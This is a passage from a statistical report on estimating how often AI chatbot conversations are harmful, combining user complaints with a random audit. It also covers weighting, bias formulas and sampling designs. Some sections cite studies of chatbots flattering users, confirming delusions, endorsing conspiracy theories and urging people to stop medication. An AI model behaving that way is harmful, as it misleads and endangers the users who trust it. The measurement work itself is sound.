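# Doubly robust estimation of AI harm rates from user reports and a random audit

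## The quantity to estimate and the data at hand

A harm rate is the share of an AI system's conversations, over a stated period, that meet a written definition of harm. Companies that run chatbots want this number to tell whether a new model is safer than the last one, and regulators and outside researchers want it to check the companies' claims. Nobody can review every conversation by hand, so the rate has to be estimated, usually from user reports and an audit. User reports are complaints or flags about particular conversations. They arrive in large numbers and cost almost nothing to collect, but they come only from people who chose to report. An audit is a random sample of conversations, drawn with probabilities fixed in advance. It represents all the conversations, but audits are small because reviewing each conversation costs money.

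Survey statisticians call this problem data integration. They combine data from volunteers on web panels, who correspond to the complaining users here, with a properly drawn survey, which corresponds to the audit. One of their tools is the doubly robust estimator, which uses two predictive models and is right in large samples if either model is right. Whether that protection is needed depends on which of the two sources includes verdicts on harm.

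### A fixed set of conversations

Number the conversations in the period from 1 to N. Give conversation i a harm label yᵢ, equal to 1 if it meets the definition of harm and 0 if it does not. The harm rate is the mean of the labels:

θ = (1/N) Σ yᵢ, summing over all N conversations.

The formula for a harm rate is simple, but deciding what goes into it is hard, and a vague choice can change the answer more than any later statistical refinement. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) suggests stating the choice in one sentence: among a given group that has a given exposure, how many harmful events occur per period? Its worked example takes conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and counts those per year in which the AI encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. Dividing that count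 by all conversations instead would give a far lower rate without making any user safer.

The definition of harm matters just as much. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025, and rated 0.076% as having severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. It found signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048%. Either figure is a reasonable answer to "how often does this happen?", but a reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell which definition of harm it uses.

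The unit of counting is also a choice. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) weights each post on the image-sharing platform Pinterest by its number of views, because one bad post can reach a million people or nobody. A chatbot conversation normally has one reader, so this report counts each conversation once.

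The harm rate also depends on which conversations make up the N. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to estimate how often OpenAI's models misbehave. They included only traffic from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and they excluded temporary chats, employee traffic, enterprise accounts, API traffic and conversations with file attachments. They rightly say that their production rates best represent this filtered traffic. Applying such a rate to ChatGPT as a whole means guessing about conversations that had no chance of being selected.

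### Features, reports and the audit

Besides its label, each conversation has recorded features xᵢ, such as its topic, language, length, model version, and perhaps a risk score from an automated filter. The indicator Rᵢ is 1 if the user reported the conversation and 0 otherwise. The indicator Iᵢ is 1 if the audit drew it and 0 otherwise. The inclusion probability πᵢ is the chance that Iᵢ equals 1.

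R and I each indicate membership of a sample. The auditor chose the inclusion probability πᵢ, so it is known. The corresponding probability of a report is unknown, and it depends on the user's mood, whether they noticed that anything was wrong, whether they could find the button and whether they thought anyone would read the complaint.

A made-up example, which will serve throughout, shows what this does to the numbers. A system holds 1,000,000 conversations in a month, and 10,000 of them are harmful, so the true harm rate is 1%. Users report 10% of the harmful conversations and 0.1% of the harmless ones:

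| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 1,000 | 990 | 1,990 |
| Not reported | 9,000 | 989,010 | 998,010 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

An analyst who has only the reports can produce several bad estimates of the harm rate. Users report 0.2% of conversations. Reports that a reviewer confirms as harmful make up 0.1% of conversations, a tenth of the true rate. Treating the reports as a representative sample gives an estimate of 50%, because half of them are harmful.

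The 1,990 reports alone cannot determine the harm rate, however they are analyzed. Users would file 1,000 reports of harmful conversations if 10,000 conversations were harmful and they reported a tenth of them, but also if 2,000 were harmful and they reported half, or if 100,000 were harmful and they reported 1%. A quantity is unidentified when different values of it would produce the same data. Yang and Kim (2020), in *Statistical Data Integration in Survey Sampling*, note that the population mean is unidentified in any volunteer sample with an unknown selection mechanism, unless further assumptions are made. Trends over time are ambiguous for the same reason. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents depends on people's readiness to report, the amount of use and the frequency of harm per use, and an increase in any of the three can raise the count. Across Pinterest's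 policies, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the measured prevalence of violations and the number of confirmed user reports.

The audit in the running example is a simple random sample of 10,000 conversations, so πᵢ is 0.01 for every conversation. On average, it includes 100 harmful conversations. It also includes about 20 that users had reported, 10 of them harmful, and this overlap is too small to learn much from on its own.

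### Weighting by the inclusion probability

With equal probabilities, the harmful share of the audit estimates the harm rate directly. Auditors often prefer unequal ones, because harm is rare and they would like to spend their reviewers' time where it is likely to be. The standard correction goes back to Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator divides each audited label by that conversation's inclusion probability:

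θ̂ = (1/N) Σ yᵢ/πᵢ, summing over the audited conversations only.

The weight 1/πᵢ is, roughly, the number of conversations that the audited one stands for. Suppose a system holds 100,000 conversations, of which an automated filter has marked 2,000 as risky. The auditor draws risky ones with probability 1/10 and the rest with probability 1/100, which gives about 200 and 980 conversations to review. Reviewers find 40 harmful conversations in the risky group and 5 in the rest. Each of the 40 stands for 10 conversations and each of the 5 stands for 100:

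(40 × 10 + 5 × 100) / 100,000 = 900 / 100,000 = 0.9%.

The unweighted share would be 45 out of 1,180, or 3.8%, about four times too high. The 5 harmful conversations outside the risky group contribute more to the estimate than the 40 inside it. Dobi and colleagues sample this way every day, drawing posts with probabilities that rise with views and with a risk score. The score helps decide which posts are sampled but is never used as a label, so a poor score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it.

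This estimate is unbiased as long as every πᵢ is above zero. Putting the indicator Iᵢ in front of each term lets the sum run over all N conversations, because those outside the audit contribute zero. The average of Iᵢ over repeated draws is πᵢ, so the average of Iᵢyᵢ/πᵢ is yᵢ, and the average of the whole estimate is θ.

That argument treats the conversations, and whether each is harmful, as fixed. Only the auditor's choice of which conversations to draw is random. This is called design-based inference. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (Dagdoug and Haziza, 2026) sets it out in modern notation. The labels and the information used to plan the sampling stay fixed, and every expectation and variance is taken over the random draw alone. Under this view, the user report Rᵢ is another recorded fact about conversation i, like its length, so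 the auditor does not have to explain it.

The same reasoning gives the error. Write πᵢⱼ for the chance that conversations i and j both enter the audit, with πᵢᵢ = πᵢ. The variance of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator is

V = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (πᵢⱼ − πᵢπⱼ) (yᵢ/πᵢ)(yⱼ/πⱼ),

summing over all pairs in the population. For a simple random sample of n conversations this shrinks to about (1 − n/N) θ(1 − θ)/n. In the running example that comes to a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, so a typical 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%. In large samples such an interval has close to its nominal coverage, meaning that about 95 audits in 100 would produce an interval containing the true rate. It gets there without any model of harm, of users or of reporting.

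The benchmark is the estimate from an audit of 10,000 labelled conversations alone. That estimate is already unbiased, though slightly imprecise, so user reports are worth adding only if they make it more precise without introducing bias.

### What it takes to trust the reports

Sometimes the audit has no harm labels, and then the reports have to supply them. Two conditions carry the weight.

Ignorable reporting is the assumption that, among conversations with the same recorded features, harmful and harmless ones are equally likely to be reported, so that P(Rᵢ = 1 | xᵢ, yᵢ) = P(Rᵢ = 1 | xᵢ). Survey papers often call this condition "missing at random". *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (Chen, Li and Wu, 2018) repeats an earlier complaint that "ignorable" is an unfortunate word for something the analyst cannot ignore, and warns against confusing "missing at random"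 with "randomly missing".

Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations about medicine doses are harmful, and all 1,000 are identical in every recorded feature. If users report 5% of the conversations regardless of harm, the reports contain 5 harmful conversations and 45 harmless ones. The harm rate among the reports is then 10%, which is the right rate for this kind of conversation, even though few are reported. If users instead report 10% of the harmful conversations and 1% of the harmless ones, the reports contain 10 harmful and 9 harmless conversations, for an apparent harm rate of 53%. Collecting ten times as many conversations of the same kind would make the analyst more confident in this figure without correcting it.

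Ignorable reporting is hard to defend for complaints about harm, since people press a report button because something went wrong. The assumption is more plausible in an application that Yang and Kim describe. A volunteer sample of 9,301 people, supplied to the Pew Research Center by eight vendors, recorded whether they voted in local elections and how often they drank. A US health survey of 441,456 people had no data on either question but recorded many of the same background variables. Volunteers may vote at a different rate from similar non-volunteers, but people don't join a web panel to report that they voted. In the running example, users report harmful conversations at a hundred times the rate of harmless ones, and for ignorable reporting to hold, the recorded features would have to account for that whole gap.

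The other condition, positivity, requires every kind of conversation to have some chance of entering the relevant sample. For the audit, this means πᵢ > 0 for every conversation. According to Dagdoug and Haziza, positivity usually fails because the sampling list misses part of the population or because a deliberate cut-off excludes units above or below some size. An auditor who skips conversations of fewer than three messages imposes such a cut-off. Dagdoug and Haziza also note that estimating the variance requires any two conversations to have some chance of being sampled together. Taking every hundredth conversation from the log violates this requirement, since neighbours in the log never enter the same sample.

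For reports, positivity fails wherever a report cannot happen, such as in a product without a report button or an automated task whose output no person reads. Yang and Kim note that an analyst can look for such failures by comparing the features of the volunteer sample with those of the random one. If a tenth of the audited conversations are in Portuguese and none of the reports are, that suggests positivity fails for Portuguese conversations. An analyst cannot check ignorable reporting this way while the unreported conversations have no harm labels, because the assumption is about those labels.

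Using the reports in this way also requires an outcome model, which predicts harm from the recorded features, and a reporting model, which predicts from the same features whether the user will send a report. Both are nuisance models, meaning that the analyst fits them only to estimate θ. They may be simple regressions or large machine-learning systems. Flexible models call for cross-fitting, which means predicting each part of the data with a model trained only on the other parts.

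### Three layouts of the data

All of the above depends on which source recorded which data. *Toward design-based inference for data integration* (Čiginas, Burakauskaitė and Kim, 2026) separates the survey literature into studies where only the volunteer sample records the outcome and studies where both samples do. For AI conversations, we also need to distinguish whether reports can be matched to logged conversations, because having labels in both sources is less useful when they can't.

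| Layout | The audit holds | The reports hold | Who is usually here | What the estimate rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Labelled audit, linked reports | Features, harm labels, inclusion probabilities | A mark on each reported conversation in the log | An operator with full logs | The random draw |
| (b) Unlabelled audit | Features and inclusion probabilities | Features and harm labels | An operator that may not review content; a researcher with usage data and donated complaints | Ignorable reporting, positivity, and at least one correct nuisance model |
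| (c) Both labelled, no link | Harm labels and inclusion probabilities, or only a published estimate | Harm labels | A regulator; an operator that strips identifiers from reports | The random draw for the audit's estimate, an assumption for the reports' |

Layout (a) is preferable because the operator knows whether a user reported each conversation in the log. The report can therefore serve as a feature for predicting harm, and the labelled audit corrects the predictions. Čiginas and colleagues prove that estimators of this family converge to the true value without any assumption about how the volunteers selected themselves, even when selection depends directly on the outcome. This layout requires the analyst to identify which members of the random sample also belong to the volunteer sample. *Data Integration by combining big data and survey sample data* (2020) includes this requirement in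 its method.

Operators do not always have that link, even when they hold both data sets. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down stores the entire conversation for up to five years, but the company detaches it from the user's ID before using it and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. It may still be possible to match a rated conversation to its copy in the log, but not by user ID, which would be the easiest key. The link can also be lost when logs are deleted. Sharma and colleagues wanted to look back to late 2024, but ordinary conversations were kept for only a limited time, so they had to use more than 500,000 rated interactions, which they describe as a different distribution from general traffic. An operator that wants layout (a) has to draw its audit and record the link while the logs still exist.

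In layout (b), the classic setting of the survey papers, both samples have features but only the volunteers' sample has the outcome. Chen and colleagues built their estimators for this layout, and Leedy and Kim (2026) still use it in *Data integration using propensity score weighting under missing at random*. For AI conversations, the most likely reason the audit lacks outcomes is privacy. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a paper on detecting psychological risk factors in chatbot replies, warns that manual checks of live traffic may be undesirable or infeasible because they expose users' conversations to human reviewers. An operator that can't make such checks can still draw a random sample and tabulate its topics and lengths, but it has harm labels only for the conversations that users sent in. Double robustness applies in this setting, but it offers less protection than the name suggests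 because both of the estimator's models rely on ignorable reporting. The operator should first ask whether an automated judge could label the audit without any person reading it. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to label their random sample this way, and a labelled audit removes the dependence on ignorable reporting.

Outside researchers often lack even the data in layout (b), because they have no random sample. Williams and colleagues tested their method on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, as a substitute. The resulting predictions of misbehaviour in production were weaker but still informative. However, a public collection is a sample with unknown selection, so it cannot replace the audit in the formulas above.

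Regulators are mostly in layout (c). The EU's AI Act requires providers of certain systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. California's SB 53 requires the same of a few frontier developers, and New York's RAISE Act will follow in 2027, though both laws cover only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control. Mengesha and colleagues, who review these laws, note that nothing requires the European authorities to consolidate the reports they receive. A regulator may therefore have incident reports and a company's published audit figure, but no way to tell whether a given incident is among the conversations the company sampled. It can then only combine two finished estimates, each with its own error. Yang and Kim call this the macro approach and describe it for pairs of random samples, where both estimates are unbiased and only their weights need to be chosen.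 An estimate built from user reports is not guaranteed to be unbiased.

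## What user reports record and whom they miss

In the running example, reviewed reports gave two bad estimates of the harm rate, and each depends on an assumption about the 998,010 conversations nobody reported. The 0.1% estimate assumes they were all harmless, and the 50.3% estimate assumes they were harmful as often as the reported ones. Reviewers judged every report correctly, so these assumptions account for the entire gap between each estimate and the true rate of 1%.

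### The size of the error

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng derived an exact formula for the second error, which Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, explain and put to the test. Let f be the share of conversations that users report, ȳ the harmful share of those reports, and σ = √(θ(1 − θ)) the standard deviation of the harm labels. Let ρ be the correlation, across all N conversations, between being reported and being harmful. Then

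ȳ − θ = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

The covariance between Rᵢ and yᵢ over all N conversations equals f(ȳ − θ). By the definition of correlation, it also equals ρσ√(f(1 − f)), where √(f(1 − f)) is the standard deviation of Rᵢ. Setting these equal and dividing by f proves the identity, which holds regardless of why people report.

In the running example, f is 0.00199 and ρ works out at 0.221, so the error is

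0.221 × 22.4 × 0.0995 ≈ 0.493, or 49.3 percentage points.

Even a correlation of 0.221 can produce a large error when users report only a small share of conversations, because the middle factor is then large. A random sample of the same size has the same middle factor, but its ρ is only about 1/√N, which is 0.001 here.

Meng also asked how large a simple random sample would have to be to do equally well on average, measured by squared error. The answer is

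n_eff = f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²,

which in this case is 0.04. The 1,990 reports are therefore worth about a twenty-fifth of one randomly drawn conversation. That sounds absurd, since one conversation can only yield an estimate of 0% or 100%. But 99 times in 100 it would yield 0%, which is wrong by a single point, and its root-mean-square error is about 10 points against 49 for the reports.

Collecting more reports in the same way would not reduce the error. Suppose the company makes its report button more prominent, and both reporting rates double, to 20% of harmful conversations and 0.2% of harmless ones. The company then has 3,980 reports, with 50.3% of them still about harmful conversations. The middle factor shrinks, but ρ rises to 0.313 and cancels the gain. A textbook confidence interval around the original estimate runs from 48% to 52%, and the extra reports would narrow it without correcting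 the estimate.

Counting unreported conversations as harmless scores much better by the same measure. Its error is 0.9 points, about what one would expect from a random sample of 122 conversations. But answering "zero" without looking at any data would give an error of only one point, which is as good as a random sample of 99. When harm is rare, any estimate near zero has a small squared error, even one that is ten times too low.

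### A test with a known answer

Checking Meng's formula on a real survey requires knowing the true value, which is usually what the survey was meant to estimate. COVID-19 vaccination was an exception, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled counts of the doses given. Bradley and colleagues compared these counts with three online surveys from the first half of 2021. One recruited about 250,000 people a week through Facebook, and the Census Bureau's survey had about 75,000 per wave. The third, run by Axios and Ipsos, had about 1,000, drawn from a panel that Ipsos recruited by mail from a list of addresses.

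By mid-May the Facebook survey overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 points, the Census survey by 14 and the Axios–Ipsos survey by 4.2. Axios–Ipsos was the smallest of the three, yet its 95% intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves, while the Facebook survey's were too narrow to have a realistic chance of containing it. In April the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses were only as informative as a random sample of fewer than 10 adults. For a population of 255 million adults, an error of 17 points implies a correlation ρ of only roughly 0.01, about a twentieth of the one in the running example.

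Reweighting a sample to resemble the population can leave large errors. All three surveys were weighted. The Facebook survey weighted on neither education nor race, which explains part of its error, but the Census survey weighted on both and was still more than ten points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one Axios–Ipsos wave using only age and gender, to approximate the Facebook survey's simpler weighting. Its overestimate rose by one point, to 2 points, when the Facebook survey's was 11. Most of the gap between those two surveys therefore came from who had answered, and weighting on recorded characteristics did not remove it. An analyst who reweights complaints by topic and language should expect similar errors to remain.

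*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply from the team that ran the Facebook survey, argues that no single number sums up a survey's fitness for every purpose. It puts the survey's effective sample size for deciding which areas need resources at thousands or tens of thousands of responses a week. The reply is partly right. The rank correlation between the survey's ranking of the states and the CDC's was only 0.31 in March, but it had risen to 0.78 by May. The survey tracked change over time badly, overstating how fast vaccination was rising.

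Small surveys can fail too. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) repeated the exercise in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 responses had an effective sample size of 2, and a designed survey with 2,700 responses had an effective sample size of only 9. Surveys of people lose their randomness when those selected refuse to answer. An audit of logged AI conversations doesn't depend on anyone agreeing to respond, so its samples can stay random, unlike those of most opinion polls, as long as the logs are complete and readable.

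### How often users give feedback, and about what

Most people who use a chatbot never press a feedback button. *UXBench* (2026), a benchmark built from the logs of AI assistants, found 65 dislikes in a sample of 40,000 sessions, or 0.16%. The same sessions contained 10,337 repeated queries and 4,773 rephrased ones, which suggests that many dissatisfied users tried again instead. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of a coding assistant called Cider Chat gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in about 2% of conversations. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found such feedback on fewer than 2% of the research reports its tools generated. But *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) found at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down in 19% of conversations with an earlier Meta chatbot. These figures count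 different things, and the first leaves out likes, but they still vary far too much to apply one product's reporting rate to another.

Little of this feedback concerns harm. In the public trial of Meta's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), users marked between 0.04% and 0.16% of the chatbot's turns as rude or inappropriate, depending on the size of the model, and more than 1% as nonsensical or incorrect. Unprompted complaints follow a similar pattern. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, used a language model to sort 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots by type of risk, and failures of validity and reliability came up most often. Users' judgments can also be disputed, as paid annotators who reviewed the BlenderBot turns that users had disliked disagreed with 21% of the dislikes. A raw count of negative feedback therefore mostly measures poor answers, and somebody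 has to review the feedback before it can be used to measure harm.

The design of the feedback button also affects what users report through it. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a 2026 usability study, gave participants scenarios in which an AI feature had gone wrong. They readily chose the thumbs buttons when an answer was unhelpful. In scenarios they considered more serious, such as potential harm, some looked for another way to report, often because they thought the thumbs were for voting. Some products do have a separate route for legal complaints or violations, so an analyst who counts only thumbs-down may miss the most serious reports, which go to another team.

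A few people can also write a large share of the reports. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied software that writes up doctors' appointments at a large US hospital system. Doctors left written feedback on 467 of 50,123 appointments, or 0.93%. Of the 470 doctors, 415 sent none, and one sent 151, almost a third of the total. Problems specific to sleep medicine made up 17% of the safety-related comments, apparently because one sleep specialist wrote so many of them. This doesn't show that the software is especially bad at sleep medicine, or that it served the silent doctors well, since a doctor who spots a wrong dose may correct the note without reporting it.

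### Harms that users like

Some harms may make a report less likely, unlike those in the examples so far. The best evidence comes from the study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues, at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over personal decisions. A small language model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, over 95% of the larger model's grades fell within one level of a human's, and the screening kept almost 90% of the conversations it should have kept.

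About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these distortions, against less than 1% in software development. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average where users had visibly adopted a false belief, which makes sense because someone whose chatbot has just agreed that the neighbours are spying on them feels vindicated and has no reason to complain. The share fell well below average only where the transcript showed that a user had acted on the AI's advice or adopted its moral judgement, and these conversations often included expressions of regret.

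This does not prove that users report such conversations less often than others. The study compares thumbs-up with thumbs-down among rated conversations, and does not report how many users gave a rating. If people rate emotional conversations more often, they may send more thumbs-down as well as more thumbs-up. Most of the flagged conversations also had only the potential for harm, so their users may not have been harmed.

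Suppose 1% of a million conversations confirm a delusion, and users dislike 0.1% of these and 0.2% of the rest. The company receives 10 dislikes of harmful conversations and 1,980 of harmless ones. The total is 1,990 reports, as in the running example, but now ρ is negative and only 0.5% of the reports concern harmful conversations, half the true rate. Without knowing how users react to a particular harm, an analyst cannot tell whether the harmful share of reports is higher or lower than the true rate.

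The harmful share of reports can also rise without any increase in harm. In the rated conversations, the prevalence of these distortions rose over 2025, most sharply around June. Sharma and colleagues could not settle on a cause, but one explanation they offer is that better models produce fewer plain failures, so users send fewer ordinary complaints and the distortions make up a larger share of what remains. In the running example, if a new model halves the 990 harmless reports and changes nothing else, the harmful share of reports rises from 50% to 67%.

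Some people harmed by an AI system have no access to its feedback button. The Claude study describes chatbots that told users their partners were abusive or narcissistic, and others that scripted messages for users to send to family members and former partners. The partners and relatives never saw these conversations. With the medical software, the patient bore the risk of a wrong dose, but only the doctor could use the feedback box.

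Even users who have a report button can report only what they recognise as harm. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, points out that two members of the same demographic group can reasonably read the same answer in opposite ways, and that one person's view can change. For example, a user may enjoy food recommendations based on their culture and later find them stereotyped. A user report therefore records one person's judgement at one moment. The audit estimates only how often reviewers applying a written definition would label an answer harmful. If that definition omits something users experience as harmful, even a perfect audit will miss it.

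### Looking for harm that nobody reported

Crime victimisation surveys measure under-reporting directly by asking a random sample of households what happened to them and whether they told the police. An audit can do the same for AI harms by labelling a random sample of conversations and checking which of the harmful ones users reported.

Without such a sample, researchers look for other records. A blog post, *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, describes a search of psychiatric notes covering 1.5 million people in Denmark from September 2022 to June 2025. The search found 38 cases in which using a chatbot had caused harm, for example by reinforcing delusions or mania. Patients could be counted without filing a complaint or blaming the chatbot. But clinicians can record only what they learn about, so 38 is a minimum.

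Public incident databases depend even more on who speaks up. The AI Incident Database and a similar monitor run by the OECD collect mainly news stories. Mengesha and colleagues warn that these databases over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow, diffuse harm. A few entries can also greatly change estimates based on them. When these researchers searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm, they found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Their estimate of the harmful conversations behind those entries rose from 2 for 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025, because some of the 2025 entries covered many users at once.

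### What reports find that audits miss

User reports are still most useful for revealing harms that nobody thought to look for. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* with an example from April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had not foreseen the problems the update would cause. Users posted examples of the new version endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication, and about a week later the company withdrew it.

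Reports are also more likely than an audit to pick up a very rare harm. Suppose a new kind of harm occurs in 10 of the million conversations. An audit of 10,000 has about a 10% chance of including at least one of them. If each affected user has a 10% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is 65%. Somebody must then notice that report among 1,990 others, but the user has at least explained what went wrong, whereas an auditor with a fixed definition of harm might read the same conversation and label it harmless.

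Dai, Raji and colleagues propose a mechanism in which people report experiences with one AI system, an administrator analyses the reports together over time, and certain findings trigger action. The GPT-4o complaints had no such mechanism and succeeded partly because the behaviour was funny and easy to reproduce, so the posts spread. Posts about a failure that affects few people, or is dull to read about, would not have spread the same way. Dai, Raji and colleagues concede that formal reports could still be biased, that people might try to game the system and that many would never learn it existed.

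Reports can also show which groups of users suffer more harm, given an assumption about how those groups report. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, define a group's report-to-incidence ratio as its number of reports, true or false, divided by its number of harmful events. Suppose teenagers hold 10% of conversations and send 30% of reports, three times their share. If their report-to-incidence ratio is at most 1.5 times the average, their harm rate must be at least 3/1.5 = 2 times the average. The weak point is the limit of 1.5, which cannot be confirmed from the reports. The hospital sleep specialist's ratio would exceed any reasonable limit of this kind.

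The same paper shows what it would take to get an actual harm rate from reports. Applied to all conversations, its formula is

θ = (f − r₀)/(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ is the share of harmful conversations that users report and r₀ the share of harmless ones. With the running example's 10% and 0.1%, this gives (0.00199 − 0.001)/(0.1 − 0.001) = 1%, which is exactly right. But an analyst who put r₀ at 0.15% instead of 0.1% would get 0.5%. Reports alone cannot supply either rate, because both depend on knowing which of the unreported conversations were harmful, and that takes a labelled random sample.

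## Drawing the random audit and sizing it for rare harms

An auditor drawing a labelled random sample must decide what counts as one unit, which list to sample from, how to sample, and how many labels to pay for. The unit and the list determine which harm rate the audit estimates, while the sampling method and the number of labels determine how precise the estimate is.

### Messages, conversations and users

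In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated how often ChatGPT users show signs of distress, and gave each estimate both per weekly user and per message:

| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

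The per-user figure is seven times the per-message figure for psychosis or mania, five times for attachment and three times for suicide. The suicide definitions differ slightly, since the message count includes implicit signs and the user count includes only explicit ones. These figures measure distress among users rather than harmful replies, but the choice of unit affects a harm rate in the same way. One qualifying message is enough to count a user for the whole week, while that user's other messages lower the per-message figure. The ratio between the two figures isn't fixed, and if a few distressed users wrote a large enough share of all messages, the per-message rate would be higher.

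The running example uses the conversation as its unit, a compromise between a single message and a user-week (everything one user did in one week). A message is quick to label, but a reviewer who reads only one reply cannot tell that the chatbot has been agreeing with a delusion for the past forty turns. A user-week captures harm that builds up over several conversations and shows how many people are affected, which is usually what the public wants to know. But it takes the longest to label, and the operator must be able to link conversations to users.

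Dobi and colleagues call the per-person version "user reach", the share of a day's users who saw at least one violating post. They suggest drawing users first and then views within each user, but the second draw can miss harm. Suppose a user had 20 conversations in a week and one was harmful. A reviewer who reads 5 of the 20 at random will miss the harmful one three times in four and label the user unharmed. The auditor therefore has to read all of a sampled user's conversations or correct for the unread ones.

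### The list to draw from

Weighting cannot correct for content missing from the list that the audit samples from. Facebook's *Understanding the Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2018) discloses that the company's sampling left out comments, search results and some less prominent parts of the site. Sampling by risk score can create a less obvious gap, because new content often has no score yet and an auditor may drop it without noticing. Pinterest avoids this by giving unscored posts a substitute score, such as the day's median, and YouTube puts unscored videos in a separate group.

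Adversarial tests use prompts that researchers wrote or selected to make a system fail, so their success rates are not harm rates. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, ran 420 multi-turn attacks on four chatbots, and 145 attacks (35%) ended with the chatbot producing the harmful content in full. No attack represents a known number of real conversations, and the test did not measure how common similar conversations are. If one real conversation in 10,000 resembled these attacks and the chatbots failed as often, such conversations would add 0.0035 percentage points to the harm rate. If one in 100 did, they would add 0.35 points.

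OpenAI makes the same point about its own tests, whose error rates it calls "not representative of average production traffic". Such tests help find failures and check whether a new model handles them better, but even the size of an improvement may differ in real use. In OpenAI's tests on difficult mental-health conversations, the share of replies that fell short of its standards dropped from 73% to 8% between two versions of GPT-5, a fall of 89%, but it estimated a fall of 65% in production traffic.

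### Ways of drawing

In a simple random sample, every set of n conversations is equally likely to be drawn. After the period ends, the auditor lists all the conversations and draws n of them at random.

Poisson sampling makes a separate random decision about each conversation, selecting it with probability πᵢ. The operator can do this as conversations arrive, without a complete list. Dagdoug and Haziza note that under this design πᵢⱼ = πᵢπⱼ for any two different conversations. All the cross terms in the Horvitz–Thompson variance then vanish, and because a harm label is either 0 or 1, what remains is

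V = (1/N²) Σ yᵢ(1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ, summing over all N conversations.

The drawback is that the auditor does not know in advance how many labels to pay for. In the running example, the number would vary around 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 100. The estimate loses little precision when harm is rare. At a harm rate of 1%, its variance is about 1% larger than with a simple random sample.

An operator that wants a fixed number of labels from a continuous stream can use weighted reservoir sampling, as Dobi and colleagues do at Pinterest. The program gives each item a random number U between 0 and 1, computes the key −log(U)/w, where w is the item's sampling weight, and keeps the m items with the smallest keys, so it never has to store more than m items. Items with larger weights tend to get smaller keys and are therefore more likely to be selected. The exact inclusion probabilities are hard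 to compute, but 1 − exp(−wτ) is a good approximation, where τ is the m-th smallest key.

Cluster sampling draws users and then reviews all of each user's conversations. It suits user-week rates, and it is convenient if the operator stores its logs by user. But it loses precision, because one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. If every user has m conversations, the variance is larger than for a simple random sample of the same size by a factor of roughly

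1 + (m − 1)c,

where c is the correlation between the harm labels of two conversations by the same user. Suppose the 10,000 audited conversations come from 500 users with 20 each, and c is 0.1. The factor, known as the design effect, is then 2.9. The audit is only as precise as a simple random sample of about 3,400, and its standard error is 0.17 points instead of 0.10.

Heavy users raise the design effect further. When users have different numbers of conversations, Σm²/Σm replaces m in the formula, and the squaring gives heavy users more weight. Suppose 400 of the 500 users have 5 conversations each and the other 100 have 80 each. The average is still 20, but Σm²/Σm is 65, so the design effect rises to 7.4. The 10,000 labels then give about as much precision as 1,350 independent ones, and the standard error is 0.27 percentage points.

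A simple random sample of conversations will also include several from the same heavy user, but its standard error of 0.10 points is still correct for this month's harm rate because the conversations are drawn without regard to who wrote them. But an analyst projecting the rate to next month has to allow for clustering by user, because the heavy users may be different people.

### Putting more labels where harm is likely

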